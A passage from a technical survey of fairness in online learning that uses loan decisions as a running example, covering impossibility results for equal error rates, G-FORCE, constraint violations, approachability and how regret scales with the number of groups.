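A lender may also lack a formula for how similar two applicants are. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) relies instead on panels of auditors who report violations, so the lender learns what counts as unfair partly from its own violations. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, gives an algorithm for this problem with regret of order T^(2/3+2b) and order T^(5/6−b) violations, for any b between 0 and 1/6. Ignoring constants, for a lender with a million applicants, setting b to 0 gives bounds of 10,000 on regret and 100,000 on violations. Setting b to 1/6 lowers the bound on violations to 10,000 but raises the regret bound to a million, which is too large to guarantee any learning.

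## Equal error rates over a history in adversarial order

A lender can also measure fairness by comparing how often it has been wrong about each group so far. Blum and colleagues prove that if applicants arrive in an adversarial order, the lender may be unable to achieve low regret while keeping false negative rates similar across groups, even if every rule it chooses from is fair. The same is therefore true of equalized odds. They also prove that a lender can keep the groups' overall error rates nearly equal by running a separate learner for each group.

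### Fair experts and fair combinations

In this protocol, the lender follows one of a finite set of experts on each trial and then sees the loss of every expert (full-information feedback). Real lenders usually get less feedback, so the impossibility results apply to them too.

An expert is fair in isolation if its average loss over the relevant applicants is the same in every group, for every possible sequence. For false negative rates, the relevant applicants are those who would repay; for equalized error rates, they are all applicants. "Refuse everyone" is fair in isolation for false negative rates, because its false negative rate is always 100%.

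A learner is α-fair in composition if its expected rates differ by at most α between any two groups whenever all its experts are fair in isolation. This must hold against every adversary who sends a number of relevant applicants from each group that grows in proportion to T.

With i.i.d. data the task is trivial, because the lender can find the best expert after a number of trials that grows only with ln|H| and then follow it. The lender's error rates approach that expert's rates, which are equal across groups. Any unfairness in the adversarial problem therefore comes from the order of the applicants.

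### A lender that ignores the group

Suppose a group-blind lender has two experts, each fair on its own. One refuses everyone, and the other is a credit check that misclassifies slightly more than a quarter of applicants in every group, whether or not they would repay.

Groups A and B are equally large, and half of each group would repay. Group A's repayers and defaulters arrive in a random mix throughout the run, but all of group B's defaulters arrive in the first half and all of its repayers in the second. The table gives the expected numbers per 10,000 applicants in a long run.

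| | A: repay / default | B: repay / default | Mistakes of "refuse everyone" | Mistakes of the credit check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1,250 / 1,250 | 0 / 2,500 | 1,250 | just over 1,250 |
| Second half | 1,250 / 1,250 | 2,500 / 0 | 3,750 | just over 1,250 |

In the first half, refusing everyone is slightly better. If the lender used the credit check often, the adversary could make everyone default in the second half. "Refuse everyone" would then finish with 1,250 mistakes, and the lender could never offset the extra mistakes it had already made. To keep regret low, the lender must therefore refuse almost everyone in the first half.

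In the second half, the adversary sends the applicants in the table. The credit check will finish with about 2,500 mistakes, and the lender has already made 1,250. To keep its regret low, the lender can make only about 1,250 more, so it has to use the credit check for almost everyone.

By the end, the lender has refused all of group A's early repayers and a quarter of its late ones, a total of 1,562 out of 2,500, or about 5/8. It has refused only a quarter of group B's repayers, because they all came late. The false negative rates differ by about 3/8, although the groups are the same size and have the same proportion of repayers.

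Blum and colleagues prove that every group-blind learner with sublinear regret has such a gap. The result also covers learners whose loss may exceed the best expert's by a small fixed percentage. The gap approaches 3/8 only when the credit check's error rate is very close to 25%. The proof guarantees a gap of at least 3/8 minus 34 times the excess over 25%, which is positive only if the excess is below about 1.1 percentage points. The run must also be long enough for such a small difference to matter.

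### A lender that uses the group

A group-aware lender can avoid this trap. It can use the credit check for group A from the start, refuse group B's applicants until they begin to repay, and then use the credit check for them too. It then refuses about a quarter of the repayers in each group.

For group-aware learners, Blum and colleagues therefore use an adaptive adversary, who sees the lender's probabilities before deciding whether an applicant would repay. The experts are "grant everyone" and "refuse everyone". Group A makes up a minority share b of applicants.

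The first phase lasts about 1% of the run, and all of group B's applicants default. An applicant from group A repays if the lender's probability of refusing is at least about 99%, and defaults otherwise. If the lender stayed below 99%, it would lose slightly more than 0.01 on average for each of these defaulters. The adversary would then make everyone default for the rest of the run, and "refuse everyone" would have a clearly lower loss. A lender with low regret therefore has to refuse some of group A's applicants with a probability of 99% or more, and these are exactly the ones who would have repaid.

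In the second phase, everyone in group A defaults and everyone in group B repays. Group A has no further repayers, so its false negative rate stays at about 99% or higher. "Grant everyone" is now wrong only about group A, and to keep up with it the lender has to grant loans to many of group B's applicants. Blum and colleagues show that it can refuse at most a fraction 0.5/(1 − b) of group B's repayers, so the gap in false negative rates is at least

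0.99 − 0.5/(1 − b) = (0.49 − 0.99b)/(1 − b).

If the minority makes up 30% of applicants, this is 0.193/0.7 ≈ 0.28.

The same argument gives a larger gap. The 0.5 comes from replacing b with 0.49, the largest share the theorem allows, when counting the mistakes of "grant everyone". If we keep b, the lender can refuse at most a fraction (b + 0.01)/(1 − b) of group B's repayers.

| Minority share b | Gap by the published formula | Gap with b left in place |
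|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

But the unfairness may affect very few people. The proof guarantees only that about one in 10,000 of the minority's applicants would repay. If there are a million applicants and 30% belong to the minority, that is about 30 people.

The proof does not work for groups of equal size. "Grant everyone" and "refuse everyone" would then each be wrong about half of all applicants in the second phase. A lender that refused everyone throughout would have no regret and a false negative rate of 100% in both groups. Blum and colleagues leave open whether a group-aware learner can always be fair when the groups and the outcomes are balanced, and the question still appears to be open.

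### Why overall error rates can stay equal

To equalize error rates, Blum and colleagues run a separate copy of Hedge for each group and update each copy only on that group's applicants.

This works because Hedge does neither much worse nor much better than the best expert. If the experts are fair in isolation, each has the same error rate in every group, so each copy of Hedge ends up close to the best expert's rate.

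The regret bound shows that Hedge does not do much worse. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, credit Gofer and Mansour with showing that Hedge with a fixed learning rate never does better at all. This follows from the total weight W, which starts at |H|:

1. No expert's weight exceeds the best expert's, which is exp(−ηL) if its total loss is L. At the end, W is therefore at most |H| exp(−ηL).
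2. On each trial, W shrinks at most by the factor exp(−ηm), where m is Hedge's expected loss, because the exponential function is convex. At the end, W is therefore at least |H| exp(−η · Hedge's total loss).

Both can be true only if Hedge's total loss is at least L.

With the best learning rate for n applicants, each group's error rate therefore lies between the best expert's rate and that rate plus √(ln|H|/(2n)). With 1,000 experts, about 1,400 applicants from each group are enough to keep the gap between groups below 5 percentage points. Blum and colleagues' proof uses a looser lower bound on Hedge's loss and requires about 99,000 applicants from each group. If the experts' error rates differ by up to κ between groups, Blum and colleagues' guarantee becomes α + κ.

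For the sequence in the first table, one shared copy of Hedge and two separate copies give very different results.

| | Shared: A | Shared: B | Separate: A | Separate: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused | 62.5% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Defaulters granted loans | 12.5% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| All mistakes | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |

The separate copies equalize the overall error rates without increasing the total number of mistakes, but they don't equalize the false negative or false positive rates. Group B's copy correctly refuses everyone in the first half. When the repayers arrive, it keeps refusing for about 833 applicants, until "refuse everyone" no longer has a better record than the credit check.

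Blum and colleagues assume that the lender knows T, and they compare the groups only at the end of the run. Guzmán and colleagues object that an expert can then count as fair although it looks very unfair along the way, for example by making all its mistakes about group A in the first year and all its mistakes about group B in the second. They require the experts to be fair at every point in time and use a learning rate that falls over time. Hedge's regret after n applicants then lies between −½√(n ln|H|) and √(n ln|H|), for every n. Once each group has had n applicants, their error rates differ by at most 1.5√(ln|H|/n). With 1,000 experts, this guarantees a gap below 5 percentage points from about 6,200 applicants per group onward, without a planned end date.

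### Two kinds of learner that fail

A single copy of Hedge that ignores the group can be almost as unfair as possible. Blum and colleagues show this with two experts and four phases of equal length.

| Phase | Applicants | Expert who is right | Expert that Hedge mostly follows | Hedge's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group A | First | First | Right |
| 2 | Group B | Second | First | Wrong |
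| 3 | Group A | Second | Second | Right |
| 4 | Group B | First | Second | Wrong |

Each expert is wrong about half of each group. In phase 1, Hedge soon starts following the first expert. That expert's lead is then so large that Hedge keeps following it throughout phase 2, until the two experts' losses are equal again. Phases 3 and 4 repeat the pattern with the experts' roles reversed. With 10,000 applicants, Hedge is wrong about roughly 1% of group A and 99% of group B. Its regret is close to zero because it makes about 5,000 mistakes in total, as does each expert. The result holds for any low-regret learner whose probabilities depend only on the difference between the experts' past losses.

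Separate learners can also have unequal error rates if they track the best expert as it changes. Algorithms such as Fixed Share do this, and can beat every single expert. Blum and colleagues' adversary sends all of group A first, and on each trial makes the expert that the learner favours wrong, so the learner errs on at least half of group A. In group B, only the first expert is wrong at first, and then only the second, each for as many trials as it was wrong about group A. Each expert therefore has the same error rate in both groups. But an algorithm that tracks the best expert needs to switch only once during group B's trials and makes hardly any mistakes about that group, so the gap between its error rates in the two groups approaches 50 percentage points.

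Ordinary Hedge would be fair here because it would react too slowly to the switch and misclassify half of group B as well. A lender that requires equal error rates may thus have to give up accuracy in one group without any benefit to the other.

### What the criterion permits

Equal error rates are also compatible with open discrimination. Blum and colleagues give the example of college admissions with two ethnic groups of equal size, in which half of each group's applicants are qualified. An official who admits everyone from one group and rejects everyone from the other misjudges half of each group, so the error rates are equal. But the false negative rate is 0% in the first group and 100% in the second.

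Blum and colleagues therefore recommend the criterion only where all mistakes are about equally harmful, as in speech recognition. They also mention medicine, where it would be wrong to experiment on one ethnic group to treat another better. In lending, denying a loan to someone who would repay it harms the applicant in a way that granting one to a defaulter may not, so adding the two kinds of mistakes together is harder to justify.

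The assumption about the experts is also demanding. Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, call it heavy and point out that Blum and colleagues do not show that such experts exist for losses in general. For equalized error rates, an expert that always gives a definite yes or no cannot meet the definition, because some sequence makes it right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. The proof for separate copies of Hedge needs a weaker assumption, because it uses only the experts' error rates on the applicants who actually arrive.

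Even this weaker condition can easily fail. In an example based on Chzhen and colleagues' impossibility proof, all high earners and 55% of low earners would repay a loan. The most accurate rule is then to grant everyone a loan, which is wrong for 45% of low earners. If 70% of group A and 40% of group B are high earners, the rule's error rate is 13.5% for group A and 27% for group B. A lender with vanishing regret against this rule has to approve almost everyone, so its error rates differ by 13.5 percentage points. Changing the order of the applicants would not help, because the best expert has unequal error rates.

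### Why exact parity is still possible

FEW guarantees exact statistical parity on every trial, even if an adversary chooses the applicants. That guarantee and these impossibility results can both hold for the same lender and the same applicants.

Suppose a lender runs FEW on the sequence for group-aware learners, with full-information feedback and with "grant everyone" and "refuse everyone" as its experts. Neither expert uses the context, so parity means that both groups have the same chance of a loan on every trial. Both experts satisfy parity in any population, so FEW's regret against them is sublinear and Blum and colleagues' theorem applies. If group A makes up 30% of applicants, FEW refuses at least about 99% of group A's repayers and at most about 44% of group B's, even though its policy never distinguishes between the groups.

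The gap arises because repayers from the two groups apply at different times, while parity compares the groups at a single moment. Pasteris and colleagues require parity only in the target population, so it does not even guarantee equal approval rates over the history. If only group A applies in a year when the lender refuses everyone, and only group B applies in a year when it approves everyone, the approval rates over the history are 0% for A and 100% for B.

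A lender could correct a gap in historical approval rates if both groups keep applying, because it knows its own decisions and can approve more applicants from the group with the lower rate. Parity, as Chzhen and colleagues note, equalizes only the action, whereas an error also depends on the outcome. With false negative rates, the adversary sees the lender's probabilities before choosing whether the applicant would repay, which determines whether the decision counts toward the rate. If all of group A's applicants default, approving more of them doesn't change the group's false negative rate.

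FEW's correction step would also need this missing information. If the lender knew in advance how contexts are distributed among each group's repayers, it could use that distribution as the target population. FEW would then give repayers in both groups the same chance of a loan on every trial. The false negative rates over the history could still differ if one group's repayers arrived mainly when the lender was refusing most people.

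### G-FORCE and stochastic arrivals

In *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, Sun, Ramirez and colleagues (2019) argue that i.i.d. arrivals are more realistic than an adversary, and give an algorithm, G-FORCE, for approximate equalized odds. Equalized odds is trivial to achieve on i.i.d. data if the experts are fair, so G-FORCE is useful mainly when the experts are biased. They treat the experts as black boxes that the lender cannot retrain, such as human loan officers.

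G-FORCE keeps a separate set of weights for each combination of group and outcome. With two groups, there are four sets, one for the repayers and one for the defaulters in each group. When an applicant arrives, the lender knows the group but not the outcome, so it chooses at random between that group's two sets and picks an expert according to the chosen weights. Once the outcome is known, the lender updates only the set for that group and outcome.

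Choosing the wrong set can cause extra mistakes. G-FORCE estimates how many and adjusts the probabilities of choosing each set so that the extra mistakes raise the two groups' false positive rates equally, and likewise their false negative rates. It also adjusts them to keep the total number of extra mistakes low. These requirements form a system of linear equations. If the system has no exact solution, G-FORCE uses the closest approximation.

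The total expected loss is at most

(1 + η) · (the best expert's loss) + 4 ln|H|/η + (extra mistakes from using the wrong set).

The bound does not guarantee sublinear regret, because the extra mistakes can grow in proportion to T.

For fairness, let r be the false positive rate of the best expert for defaulters, κ the largest gap that any expert has on its own, and Q the imbalance that remains after G-FORCE has adjusted its probabilities. In the long run, the gap in false positive rates is at most

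|(1 + η − γ) r + (1 + η) κ + Q|, where γ = ln(1 − η)/ln(1 − η − η²).

A bound of the same form holds for false negative rates. Neither bound shrinks to zero as T grows. Sun and colleagues use η = 0.35 in their experiments, which makes the factor in front of r about 0.68. If r is 0.2, κ is 0.05 and Q is zero, the bound on the gap is about 20 percentage points. With η = 0.01 it would be about 5.5 points, most of which comes from the experts' own unfairness.

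Sun and colleagues first tested G-FORCE on synthetic data with four very biased experts. Each was always right about one combination of group and outcome, and guessed at random about the other three. Group A made up 90% of the 10,000 cases. Outcomes were positive for 70% of group A and 30% of group B. The table shows the average gaps over 100 runs.

| Method | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
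|---|---|---|
| One shared set of weights | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| One set for each group | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| G-FORCE | 0.18 | 0.19 |

With separate weights for each group, the learner favours the expert that is perfect on that group's more common outcome. This outcome is positive in group A and negative in group B, so the learner makes opposite kinds of mistakes in the two groups. When Sun and colleagues raised group B's share of positive outcomes to 60%, positive became the more common outcome in both groups. Separate weights then left error-rate gaps of only about 0.02, slightly smaller than G-FORCE's 0.03 and 0.05.

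The improvements on real data were mostly modest. The experts were five standard classifiers, such as logistic regression and a decision tree. On the Adult census data, the gap in false negative rates was 0.17 with one set of weights for each group and 0.08 with G-FORCE, which increased the regret by about one mistake per hundred cases. On COMPAS the gaps fell only from 0.20 to 0.18 and from 0.27 to 0.25. On the German credit data, which had only 300 test cases, the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. On each data set, at least one of the five classifiers had smaller gaps on its own than G-FORCE did.

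## Constraints that may be violated for a while

A lender may be allowed to break the fairness constraint on some trials, as long as the violations stay small in total. It then doesn't need the constant decisions or correction steps that would keep it fair on every trial. How much this protects applicants depends on how the violations are added up.

### Accumulated violation

Let dₜ be the gap on trial t, meaning the policy's approval rate in group A minus its approval rate in group B, and let s be the slack. There are at least three ways to add up the violations:

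- The signed violation is max(0, |Σ dₜ| − sT). Gaps in opposite directions cancel.
- The net violation is Σ (|dₜ| − s). Opposite gaps don't cancel, but a trial with a gap below s makes up for one with a gap above it.
- The positive violation is Σ max(0, |dₜ| − s). Nothing cancels.

The table applies them to two learners over 10,000 trials with a slack of 0.1.

| Learner | Signed | Net | Positive |
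|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A by 0.4 for half the trials, then B by 0.4 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Favours A by 0.2 for half the trials, then neither group | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Suppose the groups are equally large, and the learner in the top row approves 70% of the favoured group and 30% of the other. In the first half, 2,500 people from group B apply and 750 get loans. At group A's approval rate, 1,750 would have. In the signed violation, extra loans to group B in the second half cancel these 1,000 missing loans, but the extra loans go to other people.

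A bound on the positive violation, unlike a bound on the signed violation, also limits how often large gaps can occur. If the total positive violation is at most 1,000 over a million trials, the gap can exceed the slack by 0.1 or more on at most 10,000 of them.

### Primal-dual learning

Under statistical parity, the best policy penalises the gap at a rate λ. A lender that knows the population can calculate λ in advance. A primal-dual learner learns λ as it goes, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it while the constraint is satisfied with slack. The policy is the primal part, and λ, called the multiplier, is the dual part. *Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization* (2012) gives an early version that uses exponential weights, as Hedge does.

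Take two equally large groups. Give each loan in group A a fairness cost of ½, each loan in group B a cost of −½, and each refusal a cost of 0. The average cost is then a quarter of the gap in approval rates. On each trial, the learner does two things:

1. It takes the action a with the lowest value of (expected loss of a) + λₜ · (fairness cost of a).
2. It sets λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(cₜ − B)).

Here cₜ is the fairness cost of the chosen action, B is the budget per trial and η is the step size. The lender grants a loan to an applicant in group A if the probability ρ that they would repay is above ½ + λ/4, and to an applicant in group B if ρ is above ½ − λ/4. The table shows five applicants in turn, with η = 0.4 and B = 0.

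| Applicant | λ | Threshold | Decision | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: group A, ρ = 0.58 | 0 | 0.50 | Grant | ½ | 0.2 |
| 2: group A, ρ = 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Grant | ½ | 0.4 |
| 3: group A, ρ = 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Refuse | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4: group B, ρ = 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Grant | −½ | 0.2 |
| 5: group B, ρ = 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.45 | Refuse | 0 | 0.2 |

Applicants 1 and 3 are identical, but the lender refuses applicant 3 because it has already granted two loans to group A. A second multiplier, with the opposite costs, would keep the lender from favouring group B.

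The multiplier also keeps a record of the violation. After five trials the costs add up to ½, and λ is 0.4 × ½ = 0.2. The maximum in the update can only make λ larger than this product, so in general

total cost above the budget ≤ λ / η.

Showing that λ stays bounded is therefore enough to bound the violation. This bounds the signed violation, since positive and negative values cancel.

With a small step size η, a large violation can build up before the penalty has much effect, but a large η makes the thresholds swing back and forth, which reduces accuracy.

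### Small fairness budgets

*Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues, 2023) analyses this method for applicants who arrive independently from a fixed distribution. In a bandit problem with knapsacks, each action earns a reward and uses up part of one or more budgets. The paper's main example is an agency that spends money on people from several groups and wants the average amount spent on each group to be within τ of the overall average. A lender is a special case in which each loan counts as spending 1.

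The agency sees each person's group and knows the groups' shares of the population. It observes only the reward and costs of the action it takes, so it must estimate the rest, for example with a linear or logistic model. It uses the highest rewards and lowest costs consistent with the data in place of the unknown values.

The tolerance τ cannot usefully be much smaller than 1/√T, because even a lottery that treats everyone alike produces random differences of that size between groups. Earlier methods for continuously varying contexts needed a total budget of at least order T^(3/4). With a million people in two equal groups, and ignoring constants, the smallest possible τ is about 0.063 under that budget and 0.002 under a total budget of order √T.

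Let λ* be the size of the multipliers that belong to the best policy within the budget. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds for a fixed step size are of order

violation: (1 + λ*)/η + √T, and regret: λ*√T + ηT.

The best step size η depends on λ*, which the agency doesn't know, so it starts with η = 1/√T, then doubles η and restarts whenever the violation passes a set limit. It also aims for slightly less than the real budget, so that the final total stays within it. With high probability, the agency then meets every budget at the end of the run, and its regret is of order (1 + λ*)√T, up to logarithmic factors.

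λ* measures how much reward a little more budget would bring. It is zero if the constraint doesn't affect the best policy. In the earlier example with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.4. Earlier bounds instead multiplied √T by the best possible reward divided by the smallest budget. With a budget of 1/√T per trial, that is of order T and guarantees nothing.

The new bound also guarantees nothing for runs of ordinary length. For a million trials, two constraints and 95% confidence, the formula for the safety margin gives at least 10 per trial, while a budget cannot exceed 1. Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are much larger than necessary. In their simulation of a programme that offers rideshare assistance or transport vouchers, the algorithm overspent the budget with a fixed step size of 0.01. The adaptive version also started at 0.01, then increased its step size to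 0.02 and finally to 0.04, where it stayed.

### When an adversary chooses the constraints

If the applicants don't come from a fixed distribution, the comparator can have an unfair advantage over the learner, because it may break the constraint early and make up for it later. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) prove in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that a learner cannot in general match the best reward achievable in hindsight within the constraints.

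For example, suppose the only constraint is that the lender must not favour group A over the run as a whole. The lender has an accurate rule that errs on 20% of applicants and a constant rule that errs on 40%. For the first 5,000 of 10,000 trials, the accurate rule favours group A by 0.4. The adversary then either changes the applicants so that the accurate rule favours group B by 0.4, or leaves them unchanged.

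If the adversary makes the change, the gaps cancel and the accurate rule is an allowed comparator. Otherwise, only the constant rule is allowed. The lender has to act before it knows whether the change will happen. Suppose it uses the accurate rule for a share f of the first half. Without the change, it ends up with a violation of at least 2,000f that it cannot undo. With the change, it makes at least 1,000(1 − f) more mistakes than the comparator. For any f, at least one of the violation and the number of extra mistakes grows in proportion to T.

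Mannor and colleagues also show that, if the best reward in hindsight is treated as a function of how often the adversary makes each choice, the learner can achieve the highest convex function that never exceeds it. With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee more. In the example, the best reward in hindsight is 80% correct decisions if the accurate rule favours group A on at most half of the trials, and 60% otherwise. The convex function falls in a straight line from 80% when the rule never favours group A to 60% when it does so half the time. The lender can therefore guarantee only the accuracy of the constant rule, even when the adversary makes the change. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) uses the same convex function and finds the learner's responses by linear programming when the constraints are linear.

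The difficulty disappears if the comparator must be fair on every trial, as Pasteris and colleagues require, because it can then never use the accurate rule. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise in which the comparator must meet the budget over every window of K trials.

Much stronger bounds are possible if the constraint is fixed and known. *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and O(1) Constraint Violations* (Yu and Neely, 2020) achieves regret of order √T with a total violation that doesn't grow with T. An earlier method by Jenatton and colleagues had regret of order T^max(θ, 1−θ) and violation of order T^(1−θ/2), for any θ between 0 and 1. Over a million trials, setting θ to ½ gives regret of about 1,000 and violation of about 32,000, ignoring constants.

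The purpose of allowing violations in this work is to save computation. As the 2016 version, *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, explains, finding the nearest policy that satisfies every constraint can be slow, so the learner only has to satisfy them in the long run. The method has limits for a lender, however. Pasteris and colleagues point out that it doesn't work with bandit feedback, and that its bounds and running time grow with the number of variables, which can be exponential. (They give its violation as order √T, but Yu and Neely's own bound is a constant.)

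For bandit feedback, Pasteris and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Castiglioni and colleagues with violation of order T^(3/4), whereas FEW has no violation. The method's regret is also higher than FEW's by a factor of order √M · T^(1/4), which is about 63 for four groups and a million trials. For statistical parity with a known population, it is therefore worse than FEW on both fairness and accuracy.

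Recent work applies multipliers to neural networks that process data about people in small batches. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) point out in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* that requiring every batch to be fair is too restrictive. Suppose a batch contains one person from each group, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the permitted gap is 0.1. Making this batch fair on its own would change the scores to 0.7 and 0.6.

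Their algorithm instead leaves the scores of the first batch unchanged and raises the multiplier. With an initial step size of 0.1, the multiplier becomes 0.1 × 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.08, where 2 is the batch size. An identical second batch would then get scores of 0.82 and 0.48. The algorithm uses the absolute gap in each batch, so favouring one group early and the other later doesn't cancel out. Unused slack still carries over to later batches.

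Troxell and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the average gap, weighted by batch size, is at most the permitted gap. They assume only that fair scores exist for every batch, which is always true for parity because everyone can get the same score. But the theorem includes no bound on how long this takes or on regret.

### Fairness as a target to approach

In *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, Chzhen and colleagues give a general test for whether a learning goal and a fairness constraint are compatible. The test builds on David Blackwell's 1956 theory of games in which a player receives several payoffs at once.

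Applicants arrive independently from a fixed distribution Q over contexts and groups. The lender sees the context, chooses an action, and learns the applicant's group afterwards. An adversary called Nature chooses the outcome, and may or may not know the group. Each trial produces a vector of payoffs, and the lender wants the average vector to converge to a target set, whatever Nature does. The set is called approachable if the lender has a strategy that ensures this.

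For statistical parity, suppose the action a is a forecast between 0 and 1 of the chance that the applicant will repay. Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares. The payoff vector is

(a/p₀, 0) for an applicant from group 0, and (0, a/p₁) for one from group 1.

For the fairness constraint, the vector's average is approximately the pair of average forecasts for the two groups, and the target set contains all pairs (u, v) with |u − v| ≤ s. For low regret, the vector has one entry for each fixed action, equal to the lender's reward minus the reward that action would have earned, and the target is that no entry is negative. To combine a goal with a constraint, the lender joins the vectors and has to reach both targets at once.

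A closed convex target set is approachable if and only if the following condition holds: for every way in which Nature might randomise the outcomes, the lender has a policy whose expected payoff vector lies in the set. The condition is necessary because Nature could otherwise repeat a plan to which the lender has no good answer. It is sufficient because of this strategy:

1. Find the point in the target set that is closest to the average payoff so far.
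2. Take the direction from that point to the average.
3. Choose the policy whose expected payoff goes least far in this direction, assuming that Nature makes it as large as possible.

Suppose the average forecasts are 0.55 for group 0 and 0.45 for group 1, with a slack of 0.02. The closest point in the set is (0.51, 0.49), so the direction from that point to the averages is (0.04, −0.04). The lender now gives lower forecasts for contexts that are more common in group 0 and higher forecasts for those more common in group 1. Like the multipliers, the direction grows with the violation and increases the penalty on further unfairness.

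The condition ensures that the next payoff, on average, does not push the total further out in this direction. So if D is the distance from the target set after t trials, one more trial raises the expected value of (tD)² by at most K, the largest possible squared distance between a single payoff and the set. After T trials, the root mean square distance is at most √(K/T). For parity alone with two equal groups, K is at most 2, so after a million trials the gap typically exceeds the slack by at most 0.002.

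The test shows, for example, that a group-blind lender may be unable to keep regret low within each group. If the groups share some contexts, and Nature makes everyone in one group repay and everyone in the other default, no single decision in those contexts is right for both groups.

### The frontier between calibration and parity

Forecasts are calibrated if they match how often people repay, so that 70% of the people with a forecast of 0.7 repay. A lender can satisfy both parity and calibration over the whole population by giving everyone the overall repayment rate as their forecast. Group-wise calibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each group, can conflict with parity.

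To measure the calibration error, take the difference between the forecast and the repayment rate for each forecast value in each group. Weight each difference by the share of the group that received that forecast, and add them all up. Chzhen and colleagues determine the smallest calibration error ε that a group-blind lender can guarantee for each permitted gap δ in average forecasts. The answer depends on the total variation distance V between the groups' contexts, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of contexts. Up to a small rounding error, and for δ between 0 and V,

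- ε = V − δ if Nature has to choose the outcome from the context alone;
- ε = 1 − δ if Nature can also use the group.

If 70% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes, and income is the only context, V is 0.3.

| Permitted gap δ | Error if repayment depends only on income | Error if it can also depend on the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

To see why the lender cannot do better, suppose that all high earners repay and no low earners do, so the two groups' repayment rates are 0.7 and 0.4. Each group's calibration error is at least the difference between its average forecast and its repayment rate. If the two average forecasts are within δ of each other, the two errors therefore add up to at least 0.3 − δ. If Nature can choose outcomes based on group, it can make everyone in group A repay and everyone in group B default, which raises this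 minimum to 1 − δ. A lender that sees only income cannot make the average forecasts differ by more than 0.3, so its total error is then at least 0.7 even without a parity constraint.

When repayment depends only on income, the lender can reach any point on the frontier by mixing two kinds of forecast. For δ = 0.1, it gives a third of applicants, chosen at random, the correct forecast for their income. It gives everyone else group A's repayment rate, 0.7. The gap is then a third of 0.3, or 0.1. The forecasts are calibrated in group A, but two thirds of group B get a forecast that is 0.3 too high, so the error is 0.2, all of it in group B. The frontier limits only the total error, so the lender doesn't have to divide it evenly between the groups.

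So far, the lender has known the distribution Q. If it has to estimate Q, the bound becomes

√(K/T) + 4m · (average error of the estimates of Q),

where m is the length of the longest payoff vector and the error is the root mean square total variation distance. (The theorem states this as a bound on the mean squared distance, but the proof bounds its square root.) With finitely many contexts, the lender can use the observed frequencies, and the additional term is also of order 1/√T. With a single continuous context such as exact income, the estimation error typically falls only like T^(−1/5), which is about 0.06 after a million applicants, ignoring constants. The lender still reaches the target, but much more slowly.

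The target can also be unknown, because it depends on V and on the groups' shares. The lender then estimates it after 1, 2, 4, 8 trials and so on, about 20 times in a million trials. It makes each estimated set slightly too large, so that the set very probably contains the true one. These margins shrink, and the lender approaches the true set under the same condition as before. Chzhen and colleagues leave open how to extend the theory to one-sided feedback.

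### What early applicants lose and what the lender gains

Approachability concerns the average over the whole history, so the learner that favours one group for half of the trials and the other group for the rest satisfies parity in this sense too. This guarantee is too weak if each person gets only one decision, as most loan applicants do. It is more defensible if the same people keep returning. An agency that funds the same schools every year, for example, can make up for a bad year later.

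A bound that holds throughout the run protects early applicants somewhat better than one that holds only at the end. For a fixed step size, the 2023 bound on the violation is of order √T and holds after every trial. Ignoring constants, in a run of a million trials this guarantees nothing for the first 1,000 trials, but it limits the average gap to 0.1 after 10,000 trials and to 0.001 at the end.

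Letting the lender exceed the slack for a while can greatly reduce its regret. In Bechavod and colleagues' lower bound for fairness on every trial, regret is of order 1/s², where s is the slack, because telling a fair rule from one with a gap of 4s takes on the order of 1/s² trials. If the lender could exceed the slack during these trials and saw every outcome, it could use each rule half of the time instead of falling back on constant rules. The gap would be 2s, and the lender would make only s more mistakes per trial than the fair rule. Its regret would be of order 1/s by the time it knew which rule was fair. With a slack of 0.001, and ignoring constants, that is 1,000 extra mistakes instead of a million.

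The applicants in this example lose very little, because the gap during learning is 0.002 instead of the permitted 0.001. They would lose much more if the lender tried a rule with a gap of 0.5. A bound on the positive violation would limit how long the lender could use such a rule, but a bound on the signed violation would allow it for half of the run if the lender favoured the other group for the rest.

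## How the bounds grow with the number of groups

A lender that distinguishes more groups has fewer applicants to learn from in each. How much this adds to its regret depends mainly on whether each group needs its own rule.

### One learner for each group

Suppose the M groups are disjoint, which means that every applicant belongs to exactly one, and the lender runs a separate copy of Hedge for each. If group g has T_g applicants, its copy has a regret of at most √(½T_g ln|H|) against the best expert for that group. Over all groups, the regret is therefore at most

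√(½ ln|H|) · Σ_g √T_g.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products Σ a_g b_g is never larger than √(Σ a_g²) · √(Σ b_g²). Setting a_g = 1 and b_g = √T_g gives Σ √T_g ≤ √M · √T, so

regret ≤ √(½MT ln|H|).

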